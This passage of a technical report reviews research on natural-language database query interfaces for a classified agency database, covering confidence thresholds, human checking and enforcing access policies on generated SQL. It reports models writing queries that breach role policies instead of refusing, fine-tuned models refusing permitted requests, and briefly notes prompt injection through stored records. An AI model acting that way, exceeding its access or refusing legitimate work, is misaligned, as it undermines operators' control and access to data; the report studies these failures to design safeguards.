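| Average over all tokens | 0.67 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Average over the tokens that matter | not tested | 0.78–0.83 |
| One model as judge | 0.72–0.78 | not tested |
| Two judges from different suppliers | 0.82 | not tested |

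In both studies, the models' stated confidence was much higher than their accuracy. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries and report its confidence, which averaged 0.97, although only 47% of the queries were right. Voss found that GPT-4o stated 99.5% confidence on average when answering questions about Wikipedia tables, but was right 76% of the time.

The two studies disagree about token probabilities. Better handling of SQL explains only part of the difference in results, since the plain average also did better in Entezari Maleki and colleagues' study. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference, but their questions and prompts differed. An agency would have to compare the scores on its own database.

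Agreement between repeated attempts was least reliable as a confidence score on the simpler queries in Richardson's test, where the model often wrote the same wrong query every time. Judges did better because they compare the query with the question. Combining two judges also gave well-calibrated scores, with a calibration error of 0.03, but a closed network may not have two strong models from different suppliers.

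A trained checker suits an agency with one stable database and a stock of queries already marked right or wrong. Richardson trained small models on such queries, and they reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only about 0.66 on new ones. The checker would need retraining for each new database.

Even a good confidence score can leave most questions unanswered. With all the signals combined, Richardson's system could answer 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. A current system should do better, because the model that wrote the queries was right only 45% of the time. But an AUROC of 0.82 still leaves many wrong queries with high scores.

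### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a method for setting the threshold so that wrong answers stay below a chosen rate. It works as follows:

1. Collect n past requests and establish, for each, whether the system's query is right.
2. Compute the confidence score of each query.
3. For each possible threshold t, count W(t), the requests that the system would have answered wrongly. A refusal counts as no error.
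4. Choose the loosest threshold that satisfies the condition below, where α is the allowed rate.

```
(W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

The added 1 stands for the next request, which the method treats as one more member of the same collection and counts in advance as answered incorrectly.

With n = 400 and an allowed rate of 5%, W + 1 can be at most 0.05 × 401 = 20.05, so the system may have answered at most 19 requests wrongly. Suppose the counts are:

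| Threshold | Answered | Answered wrongly | (W + 1) / 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 80 | 20.2% |
| 0.7 | 290 | 31 | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 240 | 19 | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 150 | 6 | 1.7% |

The method sets the threshold at 0.8. If the next request comes from the same source as the 400, the chance that the operator receives a wrong answer to it is at most 5%. That limit holds on average over the sets of 400 requests the agency might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too loose.

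The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts all requests, including the 160 that the system refused. A system could therefore satisfy it by refusing every request. An operator sees only the 240 answers, of which 19 (7.9%) are wrong.

A limit on the share of wrong *answers* is harder to meet. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of requests a system must refuse, where μ is its error rate when it answers everything:

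```
share refused ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)
```

In the example μ is 20%, so a 5% limit on wrong answers requires refusing at least 15.8% of requests. That minimum assumes a score that ranks every wrong query below every right one. With the scores in the table, the agency would have to raise the threshold to 0.9 and refuse 250 of the 400 requests. Even then, 6 errors in 150 answers are compatible with a true error rate above 7%.

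*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) offers a guarantee that limits the error rate among answers and sets a minimum share of requests answered. This is closer to what an operator needs, but such guarantees can be hard to obtain. Richardson's guarantee on the share of wrong answers held only for a limit of 40%, with 16% of the questions answered.

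### Who decides that an answer was wrong

The method's first step assumes that somebody knows which past queries were right. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the guarantee depends on that assumption. The "oracle" is whatever judges whether a query was right.

Liu and colleagues tested four open models specialised in SQL on 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of the Spider benchmark. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system answered with a query from the largest group that returned the same result, and its confidence score was that group's share of the usable queries. They set the confidence threshold on half of the questions, with an allowed error rate of 10%, and measured the errors on the other half. They repeated this over 200 random splits.

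They first marked queries in the usual way, by comparing their results with the reference query's on the one database the benchmark provides for each schema. Then they marked the same queries again, also requiring the results to match on another 24 to 59 test databases per schema. The error rate rose by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on the model and on how they split the questions.

Two SQL experts then judged 1,028 different answers from two of the models without seeing the reference queries, the scores or the earlier marks. The table shows the share of requests answered wrongly at the threshold meant to keep that share to 10%.

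| Source of the verdicts | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| All the test databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The usual marking missed about half of one model's errors and more than 40% of the other's. Stricter marking wasn't reliably closer to the experts' judgments, since its rate was too low for one model and too high for the other. The experts found that only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of those it accepted had errors. Faulty reference queries, which are also common in BIRD, are part of the reason. One looks for a student called "timmothy" in a database that stores "Timmothy", so it returns nothing, and a model that finds the student is marked wrong.

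Liu and colleagues conclude that such a guarantee applies only to the verdicts used to set it, and that anyone who reports one should name the source of those verdicts. The experts reviewed only two models and one run of each, and all four models descend from the Qwen family, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere. But the usual marking understated the error rate however the team treated the unclear cases, which is good evidence that a threshold can appear to meet its error limit while actually exceeding it by a wide margin.

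The same thing can happen with the 400 requests. Suppose the agency marked a query right whenever its result matched the reference result, and so missed 10 more wrong queries among the 240 answered. The true count is then 29, so 12.1% of the answers are wrong. The condition now gives 30/401, or 7.5%, so the threshold of 0.8 fails the 5% limit it seemed to meet.

An agency therefore needs specialists to both read the queries and compare the results. It can save some of that work by deciding in advance the lowest confidence threshold it would accept. Specialists can then skip queries that score below it, because the system will refuse to answer them.

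Extra test databases can still help. When Liu and colleagues used them both to group the candidate queries and to set the threshold, the error rate as judged by the experts fell by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. The gain came mostly from a change in which questions the system refused, since across all four models it returned the same SQL as before for 97% of the answers.

### When new requests stop resembling old ones

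The guarantee holds only if future requests resemble past ones. A crisis is likely to break this assumption. Operators who used to ask for weekly counts at familiar ports may start asking about the last two hours, a new stretch of coast or a type of vessel that nobody had tracked. The model may misread such questions more often and still write the same query 24 times out of 24, so the scores may not fall when accuracy does.

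Kotte measured this on other tasks with checkable answers, such as extracting names from text. When the threshold came from one dataset and the requests from another, the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer helped when the data changed gradually, but it didn't solve the problem. It also requires finding out quickly whether each answer was right, which an agency in a crisis could rarely do.

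The old 400 requests can also become unrepresentative after a smaller change, such as a new language model, a redefinition of "foreign" or a group of operators with a different authorised view. The agency should then mark a new set, and until it has one, the interface shouldn't display the old guarantee.

### The cost of a refusal

In the example, the system refuses 160 requests, or 40% of the total. It would have answered 99 of them correctly and 61 incorrectly. After a refusal, an operator who has an hour can ask a data specialist, but one with five minutes may have to decide without the number or use an older one.

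The right threshold depends on these costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c and a refusal costs r. If p is the probability that the query is right, the system should answer when:

```
p > (c − r) / (c + 1)
```

If the penalty is 9 for a wrong answer and zero for a refusal, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. If the penalty for a refusal is 2, the threshold falls to 0.7. This calculation requires a calibrated score, because it treats the score as the true probability that the answer is correct. Research on medical databases takes a similar approach. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes questions the database can't answer and a shared test whose official score penalises wrong answers.

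Operators may also reword a refused question until the system answers. If the chance of a wrong answer is limited to 5% per request, three attempts could raise it to as much as 15%. Even the 15% figure holds only if the reworded questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and they probably don't, since the system has already had trouble with them.

### Asking the operator instead

If the system is unsure what the operator meant, asking one short question can resolve the doubt, but refusing to answer can't. The operator's reply also puts a little more of their intent in writing, which gives a checker firmer evidence to compare the query with.

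A low confidence score is a poor signal for when to ask the user for clarification. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of "the average rental price per day" for films. If two films cost $6 each to rent, one for two days and one for six, the average of their daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average number of days is $1.50. All four models they tested chose the first reading, so agreement among them would have suggested high confidence.

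Xu and colleagues built 204 tests of this kind. Each has one request that leaves a choice open and two that each spell out one of the possible readings. The models usually computed either reading when the request spelled it out. The prompt also told them to include SQL for other readings, but for the open request they returned both readings in only 15% to 58% of the tests where they could compute both. Recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, had this weakness too.

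Commercial assistants mostly stop before answering when they detect an open choice. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's assistant rejects a question it classifies as ambiguous, while Databricks' asks for clarification if its developers have instructed it to. Xu and colleagues propose answering every reading instead. For the port question, the interface could show "2 different tankers, 3 sightings", and the operator would pick the relevant number without typing. In simulated conversations, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking for clarification. It works less well with several open choices, since three choices with two readings each give eight answers.

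The interface can also limit its questions to choices that affect the answer. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) runs the candidate queries first and asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the result. For the port question, the interface would ask "ships or sightings?" in week 12 but not in a week when nobody sighted the same tanker twice.

The test used invented sales data with one open choice about meaning and three about duplicate records. Running a single query and returning its result gave a wrong answer in 580 of 1,920 simulated cases. Asking about all four choices removed the errors, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant. Asking only about the choices that mattered also removed the errors and required about 0.8 questions per request. However, it took 13 or 14 query runs per request, which would use substantial computing time on a large database.

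The perfect result depends on a simulation in which users always replied truthfully and the correct reading was always among the candidates. If every candidate misreads "foreign" in the same way, the candidates don't differ on that word, so the interface won't ask the user about it.

A specific question such as "Should I count a tanker seen twice as one ship?" is easier to answer than "Please clarify your request." *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model draft a query and then ask specific questions about its guesses, one at a time, starting with the most important. But an operator can't say which of two similar columns holds the current flag, or whether the port's code is 'P' or 'Port P'. When the doubt is about the database, the interface should decline and pass the request to someone who knows the tables.

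## What the operator can and cannot catch

Automatic checks and confidence thresholds let some wrong queries through, so the usual safeguard is for a person to check the result before acting on it. How well this works depends on what the interface shows and whether the operator can understand it.

### What an interface can show

Suppose the model leaves DISTINCT out of the port query, so the answer is 3 instead of 2. The interface could show the operator any of the following:

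| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Result only | 3 |
| SQL | the full query, beginning `SELECT COUNT(v.name)` |
| Paraphrase | "Number of sightings of tankers with a foreign flag in port P, week 12" |
| Steps | 1. Match each sighting with its vessel. 2. Keep foreign tankers in port P in week 12. 3. Count the rows. |
| Rows counted | Birch, Monday; Birch, Tuesday; Cedar, Wednesday |
| Assumptions | "Foreign" refers to the flag; "this week" is week 12; every sighting counts |

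An operator who sees only the 3 has nothing to compare it with. The SQL contains the fault, but the operator has to know that a join can repeat a ship to find it. In the paraphrase, the only clue is the word "sightings", which is easy to miss. The list of rows is the easiest to check, because Birch appears twice.

The operator can't tell from a list of rows that the query wrongly left out a record. If the query drops Cedar because its flag is blank, the operator would notice only if they already knew about Cedar. Showing the result after each step helps in some of these cases. For example, if the query looks for 'Port P' instead of 'P', the list has rows until the step that selects the port, and then it is empty.

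In 1974, E. F. Codd, the IBM researcher who devised the relational model behind SQL, proposed in "Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User" that a system should paraphrase a user's question before searching the database. *Codd's Dream*, by jpmonteiro, explains that a "casual user" was someone other than a trained computer specialist. *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978) described an experimental system for such users, at about the time LADDER began to show its own paraphrases. An early objection was that people had trouble comparing the paraphrase with their original question.

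Linking the explanation to the question can make the two easier to compare. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes SQLsynth, a tool for people who prepare training examples. A language model matches each step of the explanation to the words of the question it covers, and the tool points out words that match no step. In an operator's interface, an unmatched "foreign" would suggest that the query has no condition on the flag, though the model can get the matches wrong.

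### How well people find and fix errors

*SQLucid* (2024) reports the most encouraging results, from a test of the interface of the same name with 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. The interface uses fixed grammar rules to translate the query into numbered steps, and it highlights the column each phrase refers to. It can also show the result after any step, and the user can change the query by rewriting a step in ordinary words.

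The researchers compared it with two older tools that they had rebuilt around the same text-to-SQL model. MISP shows the user multiple-choice questions, and DIY has drop-down menus for correcting which column a word refers to. Participants had ten minutes with each tool to answer eight questions from the Spider benchmark.

| Tool | Questions finished (of 8) | Correct among those finished | Confidence (1 to 7) |
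|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.79 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.42 |

With every tool, the model's first query was right only about half the time. MISP's users accepted a wrong query in 44% of the questions they finished, so they improved very little on the model's first attempts. SQLucid's users found and fixed many more errors. Those who had never used SQL answered 5.4 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 5.9 for the experts. This is good evidence that people who can't read SQL can check a query if they see it in another form.

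Users accepted a wrong query in 15% of the questions they finished with SQLucid, though they were very confident on average. In a second test with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with the written steps alone and only 84.3% with the highlighting and intermediate results added. The additions helped people finish more questions (6.4 instead of 4.9) and feel more confident. A display that raises confidence more than accuracy could make operators less careful.

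Some errors are also hard to see in any list of steps. One of the researchers answered 100 questions with SQLucid and got 89 right. In one failure, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored "France". The step with that condition reads naturally, and so would a step with a condition on 'Port P'.

STEPS, an earlier tool from the same group, had almost the same results. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports 86% accuracy for STEPS, compared with 68% for DIY and 57% for MISP. In both studies, the developers tested their own tool on students, with a model that was wrong often enough to give users a reason to read every query. People may read queries less closely when most of them are right.

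Ning and colleagues got a less encouraging result in the user study that followed their analysis of model errors. Their 26 participants repaired wrong queries from three models, with or without help:

| Help available | Repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None: edit the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 seconds |
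| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy and overall time could easily be due to chance. The dialogue was the least popular and sometimes introduced new errors. For example, when a participant asked it to change a column in one part of the query, it also changed the join.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about operators. Every query was wrong, so the study measured how well people repair errors more than whether they notice them. The researchers also counted an attempt as direct editing when the participant ignored the help offered. Experts ignored the explanations about half the time, so the direct-editing group may have included more attempts by people who didn't need help.

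Most participants found the step-by-step explanation useful for finding the faulty part of a query, but half said it didn't help them repair the fault. This matters less in an agency with data specialists, because an operator who notices that a query counts sightings can send it to one of them to fix.

### The burden of checking

Knowing SQL doesn't guarantee a good check. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, recruited 20 data analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial interface built on GPT-4o, which showed its SQL and let them edit the query before running it. The other ten wrote SQL by hand. Everyone answered the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints that named the relevant columns.

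The interface's users took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. With so few people, the accuracy gap could be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant whose system kept timing out. Both groups produced just over four correct answers an hour. Ipeirotis and Zheng conclude that the interface moved the work from writing queries to checking them, and they found no sign that the checking protected accuracy.

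An earlier version of their paper reported higher accuracy with the interface. They later found that they couldn't trace those figures to the raw data, so they regraded every query and published the data. The new figures are therefore more trustworthy, although the study is still small.

More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the interface's ten users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. They could see the condition, `'%Adam%'`, on the screen.

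Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of four of the interface's users thinking aloud. When these users said something positive during a task, their final answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 38% when they didn't. That difference could easily be chance, and there was almost none among participants who wrote SQL by hand. Confusion was more informative. The interface's users solved 31% of the tasks on which they sounded confused and 67% of the others. A supervisor therefore learns little from an operator saying that a query looks right, but has reason to stop if the operator can't see why it joins two tables.

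The study can't show how often users fixed a wrong query or broke a correct one, because the system didn't record the model's original SQL.

Newer models don't remove the problem. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 participants tried to repair difficult queries that they knew were wrong. Each participant could use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, for three of four tasks. With ChatGPT, they completed 32 of 43 attempts, but 9 of those 32 repairs were wrong. Without it, they completed 5 of 16 attempts, and only 1 of those repairs was right.

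In a typical attempt, participants spent 5.5 minutes working out what the question and the query meant and only 1.3 minutes verifying a repair. They knew there was an error to find, yet in 29% of attempts they never reached verification, usually because they ran out of time or gave up. This suggests that an operator under time pressure may skip the check.

GPT-5.4 did better alone, repairing the same queries correctly in 90% to 100% of trials when asked to debug them. People using the model did worse partly because of how they prompted it. Only about a quarter of their prompts asked it to find or fix the fault, and only five of the 60 prompts that involved SQL included the whole query, the task and the schema. Each task also came with a written statement of what the query should do, which an operator's live question lacks, so these results don't establish that the model should do the checking.

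In all of these studies, the researchers also supplied the question. Real operators know what they meant, which might help them notice that a paraphrase says "flag" when they were thinking of owners, but they also have other work to do. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose testing this directly by planting wrong queries among right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people catch, both with the SQL visible and with it hidden. An agency could run this test in training sessions, where nobody would act on the answers to the planted queries. The share caught would correspond to an automatic checker's detection rate.

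### Operators who can't read the query

The people who gain most from a natural-language interface are the least able to check its SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest starting with teams that know SQL and treating wider use as a separate decision. This is cautious, but it keeps the system from the operators agencies would buy it for. The benefit to them can be large. In an earlier test that Ipeirotis and Zheng cite, people with little SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks using an interface called NaLIR, compared with 56 using a filter-based search tool.

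SQLucid's results suggest a better compromise, which is to give these operators something they can check. For a count, it could be a short form with the same fields every time:

```
Counting:   different ships       [change to: sightings]
Foreign:    by flag               [change to: by owner]
Type:       tanker                [change]
Port:       P                     [change]
Period:     Mon 16 – Sun 22 March [change]
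No flag on record: 0 tankers sighted in port P
```

The first two lines show choices the operator may not have known the system was making. The last line covers ships that the flag condition would silently drop. A fixed layout also has an advantage over a sentence, because an operator who uses it every day knows where to look for the word "sightings".

As with automatic back-translation, a fixed program rather than a model that has seen the question should fill in the form from the query itself. If the program can't fit a freely written query into the form, the interface should tell the operator.

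The filters should be editable in the same place. In SQLucid, users type a correction and a model translates it into SQL. The model produced exactly the right piece of SQL 90.6% of the time, so a correction can introduce a new mistake. A menu that switches "by flag" to "by owner" avoids this because an ordinary program can make the change. Free text is still useful for corrections that aren't on the menu.

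The form can also give the operator something to compare the answer with. If the interface shows that the same count was 2, 1 and 2 in the three previous weeks, a 9 will look odd. This won't expose an error that affects every week, such as a wrong definition of "foreign", or one that produces a plausible count, such as 3.

The form works only if the operator reads it. An operator who has seen forty correct forms may not read the next one, especially if it lists many assumptions. The interface could highlight only the choices that would change the answer, using the test AskWise uses to decide which questions to ask.

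### Review by a second person

When a request could have serious consequences, such as boarding a ship or investigating a person, an agency can require a second person to check the query. The user studies above tested people working alone, so they don't directly measure how much this helps, but they do suggest how to organise it.

A reviewer who receives the question, the SQL and a believable answer is in much the same position as the interface's users in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, who often accepted wrong queries. It is safer to start with only the operator's question and a note on how the operator will use the answer. The reviewer writes down what the query should count and which records it should include, asks the operator about anything unclear, and only then looks at the generated query. For the most serious requests, the reviewer could write a separate query by hand and compare the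 results.

In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, writing a query by hand took about ten and a half minutes on average, on small public databases with hints. At that rate, a staff that asks 300 questions a day would need about 52 hours of reviewing. If only 12 of those questions have serious consequences, reviewing only those would take about two hours. The agency should choose which questions to review by what the answers will be used for, not by how complicated the queries look, since the port query is short but easy to get wrong.

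When the two queries disagree, the generated one may still be right, since the people who wrote SQL by hand in that study were right only 64% of the time. The disagreement does give the operator and the reviewer a specific difference to discuss, such as 2 ships or 3 sightings.

The reviewer should run both queries under the operator's access rights, so that a difference in clearance doesn't look like a difference between the queries.

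This kind of review differs from supervisory approval, which the FBI requires for some searches of intelligence data. A supervisor who approves a search decides whether the operator may make it, but the query can still be a mistranslation of the operator's request.

### Requests that change the data

Unlike a wrong answer, a wrong change to the database affects everyone who uses it afterwards. The simplest protection is to run the interface under a read-only database account. If operators need to make changes, those requests should follow a separate path. The user studies above covered only questions, so the following steps are based on how databases work, not on measured error rates.

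Suppose an operator types "Remove the duplicate Birch sighting from this week", and the model writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM sightings
WHERE vessel = 'Birch' AND port = 'P' AND week = 12;
```

This deletes both of Birch's sightings, Monday's and Tuesday's. They weren't duplicates, and even if they had been, the operator wanted to keep one.

The software first previews the change by running a SELECT with the same conditions and showing the two rows that would be removed. For an update, it shows the old and new values side by side. This is a more reliable check than any preview of an answer, because the operator can see the exact effect without understanding the query. But an operator can't read 5,000 rows, so the software should refuse large changes or send them to a specialist.

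The second step is to stage the change. The software saves the list of affected rows and their proposed new values in a separate table, without changing the live data. A second person then approves that list rather than the sentence the operator typed.

After approval, the software should delete only the rows on the saved list instead of running the DELETE again. If a clerk had entered a Thursday sighting of Birch in the meantime, the original command would remove three rows when the approver had seen only two. The software should also cancel the whole deletion if any listed row has changed since the preview. Databases support this through transactions, which group operations so that either all take effect or none do.

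Finally, the software keeps the old rows so that someone can restore them. Restoring them should be recorded as a new change, because deleting all trace of the mistake would make later reports impossible to explain. Restoring the rows can't correct what people did while they were missing. If the sightings were missing from Tuesday to Friday, every count of tankers from those days may be wrong, and someone has to find the operators who relied on those counts.

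On a classified database, even the preview can mislead. Suppose an operator with a Secret clearance asks to delete Cedar from the vessels table because there seem to be no sightings of it. Many databases can automatically delete the records linked to a deleted one, which here would remove Cedar's Top Secret sighting. A preview limited to records the operator is cleared to see would show only the vessel record, but a complete preview would reveal the hidden sighting. The software could instead send every request to delete a vessel to an approver cleared for all the sightings, so that the referral would not reveal whether hidden ones exist.

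## Enforcing clearance and need-to-know on generated queries

An interface to a classified database must restrict each operator to the data they are authorised to see, whatever query the model writes. Software can apply the access rules at several points between the question and the data, which differ mainly in what happens when the model makes a mistake.

| Where the rule applies | If the model makes a mistake |
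|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The forbidden query goes to the database |
| The schema in the prompt | The model guesses a hidden column, or uses a permitted one that doesn't fit the question |
| The decoding step, where a program limits the columns the model can write | The model can't write the forbidden column, but may write a permitted one that doesn't fit |
| A checker between model and database | An ordinary program rejects the query; a second model may let it through |
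| The database | The database refuses the query or leaves out the forbidden rows |

### A role's policy

Many organisations use role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "port analyst", and then assign people to roles. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, define a role's policy as a set of triples, each made up of a table, a column and an operation. The operations are reading, adding, changing and deleting. The port query needs six triples:

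```
(vessels, name, SELECT)     (sightings, vessel, SELECT)
(vessels, flag, SELECT)     (sightings, port, SELECT)
(vessels, type, SELECT)     (sightings, week, SELECT)
```

Write Π for the role's policy and Perm(Y) for the triples that a query Y uses. The query complies if all of its triples are in the policy:

```
Perm(Y) ⊆ Π
```

An ordinary program can test this by parsing the query. The test does not show whether the query is correct, since the port query without DISTINCT uses the same six triples.

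Triples also don't specify rows, and in classified data each row has its own marking. An operator with a Secret clearance and one with a Top Secret clearance may hold the same six triples but be allowed to read different sightings. A policy for such data therefore also needs a condition on each row.

Need-to-know is harder to express through roles because it depends on the task, not just the job. In the QueryIQ example, the agent's role may well permit every column in the suspect's profile, even though the request didn't call for them. An agency could get closer to need-to-know by keeping a table of who works on which case and limiting each session to the records of the case the operator has opened.

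### Rules in the model's instructions

The simplest method is to put the policy in the prompt and tell the model to refuse forbidden requests. Fei and Yang tested how well models do this with questions from the benchmarks Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, the last of which also includes requests to change data. For each of 53 databases, a language model proposed plausible roles and policies, and four specialists reviewed them. Pairing the questions with the roles produced 21,502 cases. A program parsed each reference query to check whether the role was allowed to run it.

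A violation is a case where the model writes a query when it should refuse, or writes one that uses something the role's policy does not allow. The table gives violations as a share of all cases.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
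| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Snowflake-R1-7b is a small open model specialised in SQL, the kind an agency might run on a closed network. About 65% of the BIRD cases called for a refusal, so its violation rate of 65.1% means it hardly ever refused. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that the request required changing the data, which the role did not permit, but then produced a query that only read the records instead of refusing.

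These rates don't predict how often an agency's system would fail. The models are about a year old, and roughly half to three-quarters of the benchmark cases were forbidden, while real operators probably ask for forbidden data much less often. The labels also depend on the reference queries, which in BIRD are often faulty. If a reference query uses the wrong column, the benchmark may label a permitted request as forbidden. Still, faulty labels can't explain the gap between 8% and 65%, because the benchmark used the same labels for every model.

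Fine-tuning makes models refuse more often, including when they shouldn't. On Spider, it cut the violation rate of another SQL model, Llama3-SQLCoder-8b, from about 50% to 6%. But the fine-tuned model refused permitted requests in 20% of all cases, and the share of permitted requests that it answered correctly and within the policy fell from 61% to 45%.

Fei and Yang also tested row-level rules in a pilot with 298 cases from five databases. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of cases and wrongly refused in 9.2%, while the coder version of DeepSeek broke them in 50.3%. The pilot is too small to rank models, but its rules are the closest in these tests to rules based on markings.

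Text in a request or a stored record can also steer a model's output, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes, so enforcement must not depend on the model following its instructions. The same paper calls it impractical for the user to approve every step. On a classified database, approval would also be a weak safeguard, because the user doesn't know which hidden records a query would touch.

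Another reason instructions are still useful is that a model with the policy in its prompt can often refuse a request before the database blocks the query. Fei and Yang point out that when the database blocks a forbidden query, the operator gets neither an answer nor a clear refusal.

### Hiding part of the schema

Leaving the names of forbidden tables and columns out of a model's prompt gives it less information to misuse. Fei and Yang compared prompts containing the full schema with prompts containing only the parts the role may use. The last two columns of the table give the average number of forbidden queries per run that would have returned the right result. Each run had about 1,530 BIRD questions.

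| Model | Violations, full schema | Violations, limited schema | Right but forbidden, full | Right but forbidden, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 65.1% | 55.3% | 494 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 49.9% | 40.1% | 329 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7% | 26.8% | 43 | 30 |

The limited schema prevented most queries that would have disclosed a forbidden answer. But GPT-5-mini's violation rate doubled, probably because the schema no longer showed when a question needed a forbidden column. The model guessed the real name of a hidden column 144 times per run, compared with 69 uses of forbidden columns with the full schema. For questions it should have refused, it also wrote 266 queries per run that used only permitted columns, up from 126.

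The database would run those 266 queries because they use nothing forbidden. The operator would receive a plausible answer to a different question, so hiding the schema had turned some access violations into silent errors. For example, if a role has no right to the "flag" column and the prompt leaves it out, a model asked for foreign tankers in port P may count all tankers and return 3.

An agency may have to hide parts of the schema, since even the name of a table can be classified. The interface then needs a way to recognise questions that the visible columns can't answer. One option is to instruct the model to list the facts a question requires and decline to answer if it can't find a column for each, though Fei and Yang did not test this.

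### Limiting what the model can write

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes PCC-SQL, which applies the access policy during decoding, as software picks the model's output one token at a time.

The policy sets how a query may use each column. A public column may appear anywhere in the query, and a hidden column may not appear at all. A "condition only" column may appear in filters and joins but not in the output. An "aggregate only" column may appear only inside a count, sum or average. For example, if salary is "aggregate only", a query may return `AVG(salary)` but not `salary`.

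PCC-SQL works as follows:

1. Before each token, a program reads the SQL written so far and works out whether the next column would be output, part of a join, part of a filter or inside an aggregate.
2. It looks up which columns the policy permits in that position.
3. It sets the probability of all other columns to zero, so the model can't pick them.
4. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses.

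After `SELECT`, the program blocks `salary`, but after `SELECT AVG(` it allows it.

PCC-SQL produced no policy violations with any of three open models on three sets of questions. When Miyamoto and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same kind of policy in a prompt, its queries broke the policy on 20.4% of the questions based on Spider. PCC-SQL used at most about 10% more tokens than a simple prompt. It changes the model's token probabilities, so Miyamoto and colleagues could use it only with open models.

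The guarantee covers only part of SQL, leaving out UNION, window functions and CASE expressions, among others. It applies only to columns, so it can't stop a Secret-cleared operator from reading a Top Secret row. Even an "aggregate only" column isn't fully protected, since the average salary of one named person is that person's salary.

PCC-SQL has the same weakness as a limited schema, because a model that can't use the column it needs may use another. With Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the system returned a compliant, working query for 83% of the permitted questions based on Spider, but only 48% gave the same result as the reference query. On the questions based on BIRD, the figures were 80% and 18%. The model would have got many of these questions wrong without any restriction, so the gap doesn't measure the harm done by blocking columns. But it does show that a compliant query gives the operator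 little evidence that the answer is right.

Miyamoto and colleagues also count it as a success when the system answers a forbidden request with a compliant alternative, such as an average salary instead of one person's. This can be useful only if the interface notifies the operator that it has changed the question.

### A checker between the model and the database

A checker reads the finished query before the database runs it. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested a language model as the checker. They gave each database in their versions of Spider and BIRD four roles, from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. They compared three setups: a model that received the policy and decided by itself, a pair of models in which one wrote the query and the other checked it, and models fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

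Refusals were scored with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. A perfect score is 1.

| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a second call to check the query | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Adding a checker helped on both benchmarks. The fine-tuned model did best on the kind of database it had trained on and much worse on the other, as with the fine-tuning in Fei and Yang's study. An agency that relied on this model would have to retrain it for each database and probably after each policy change.

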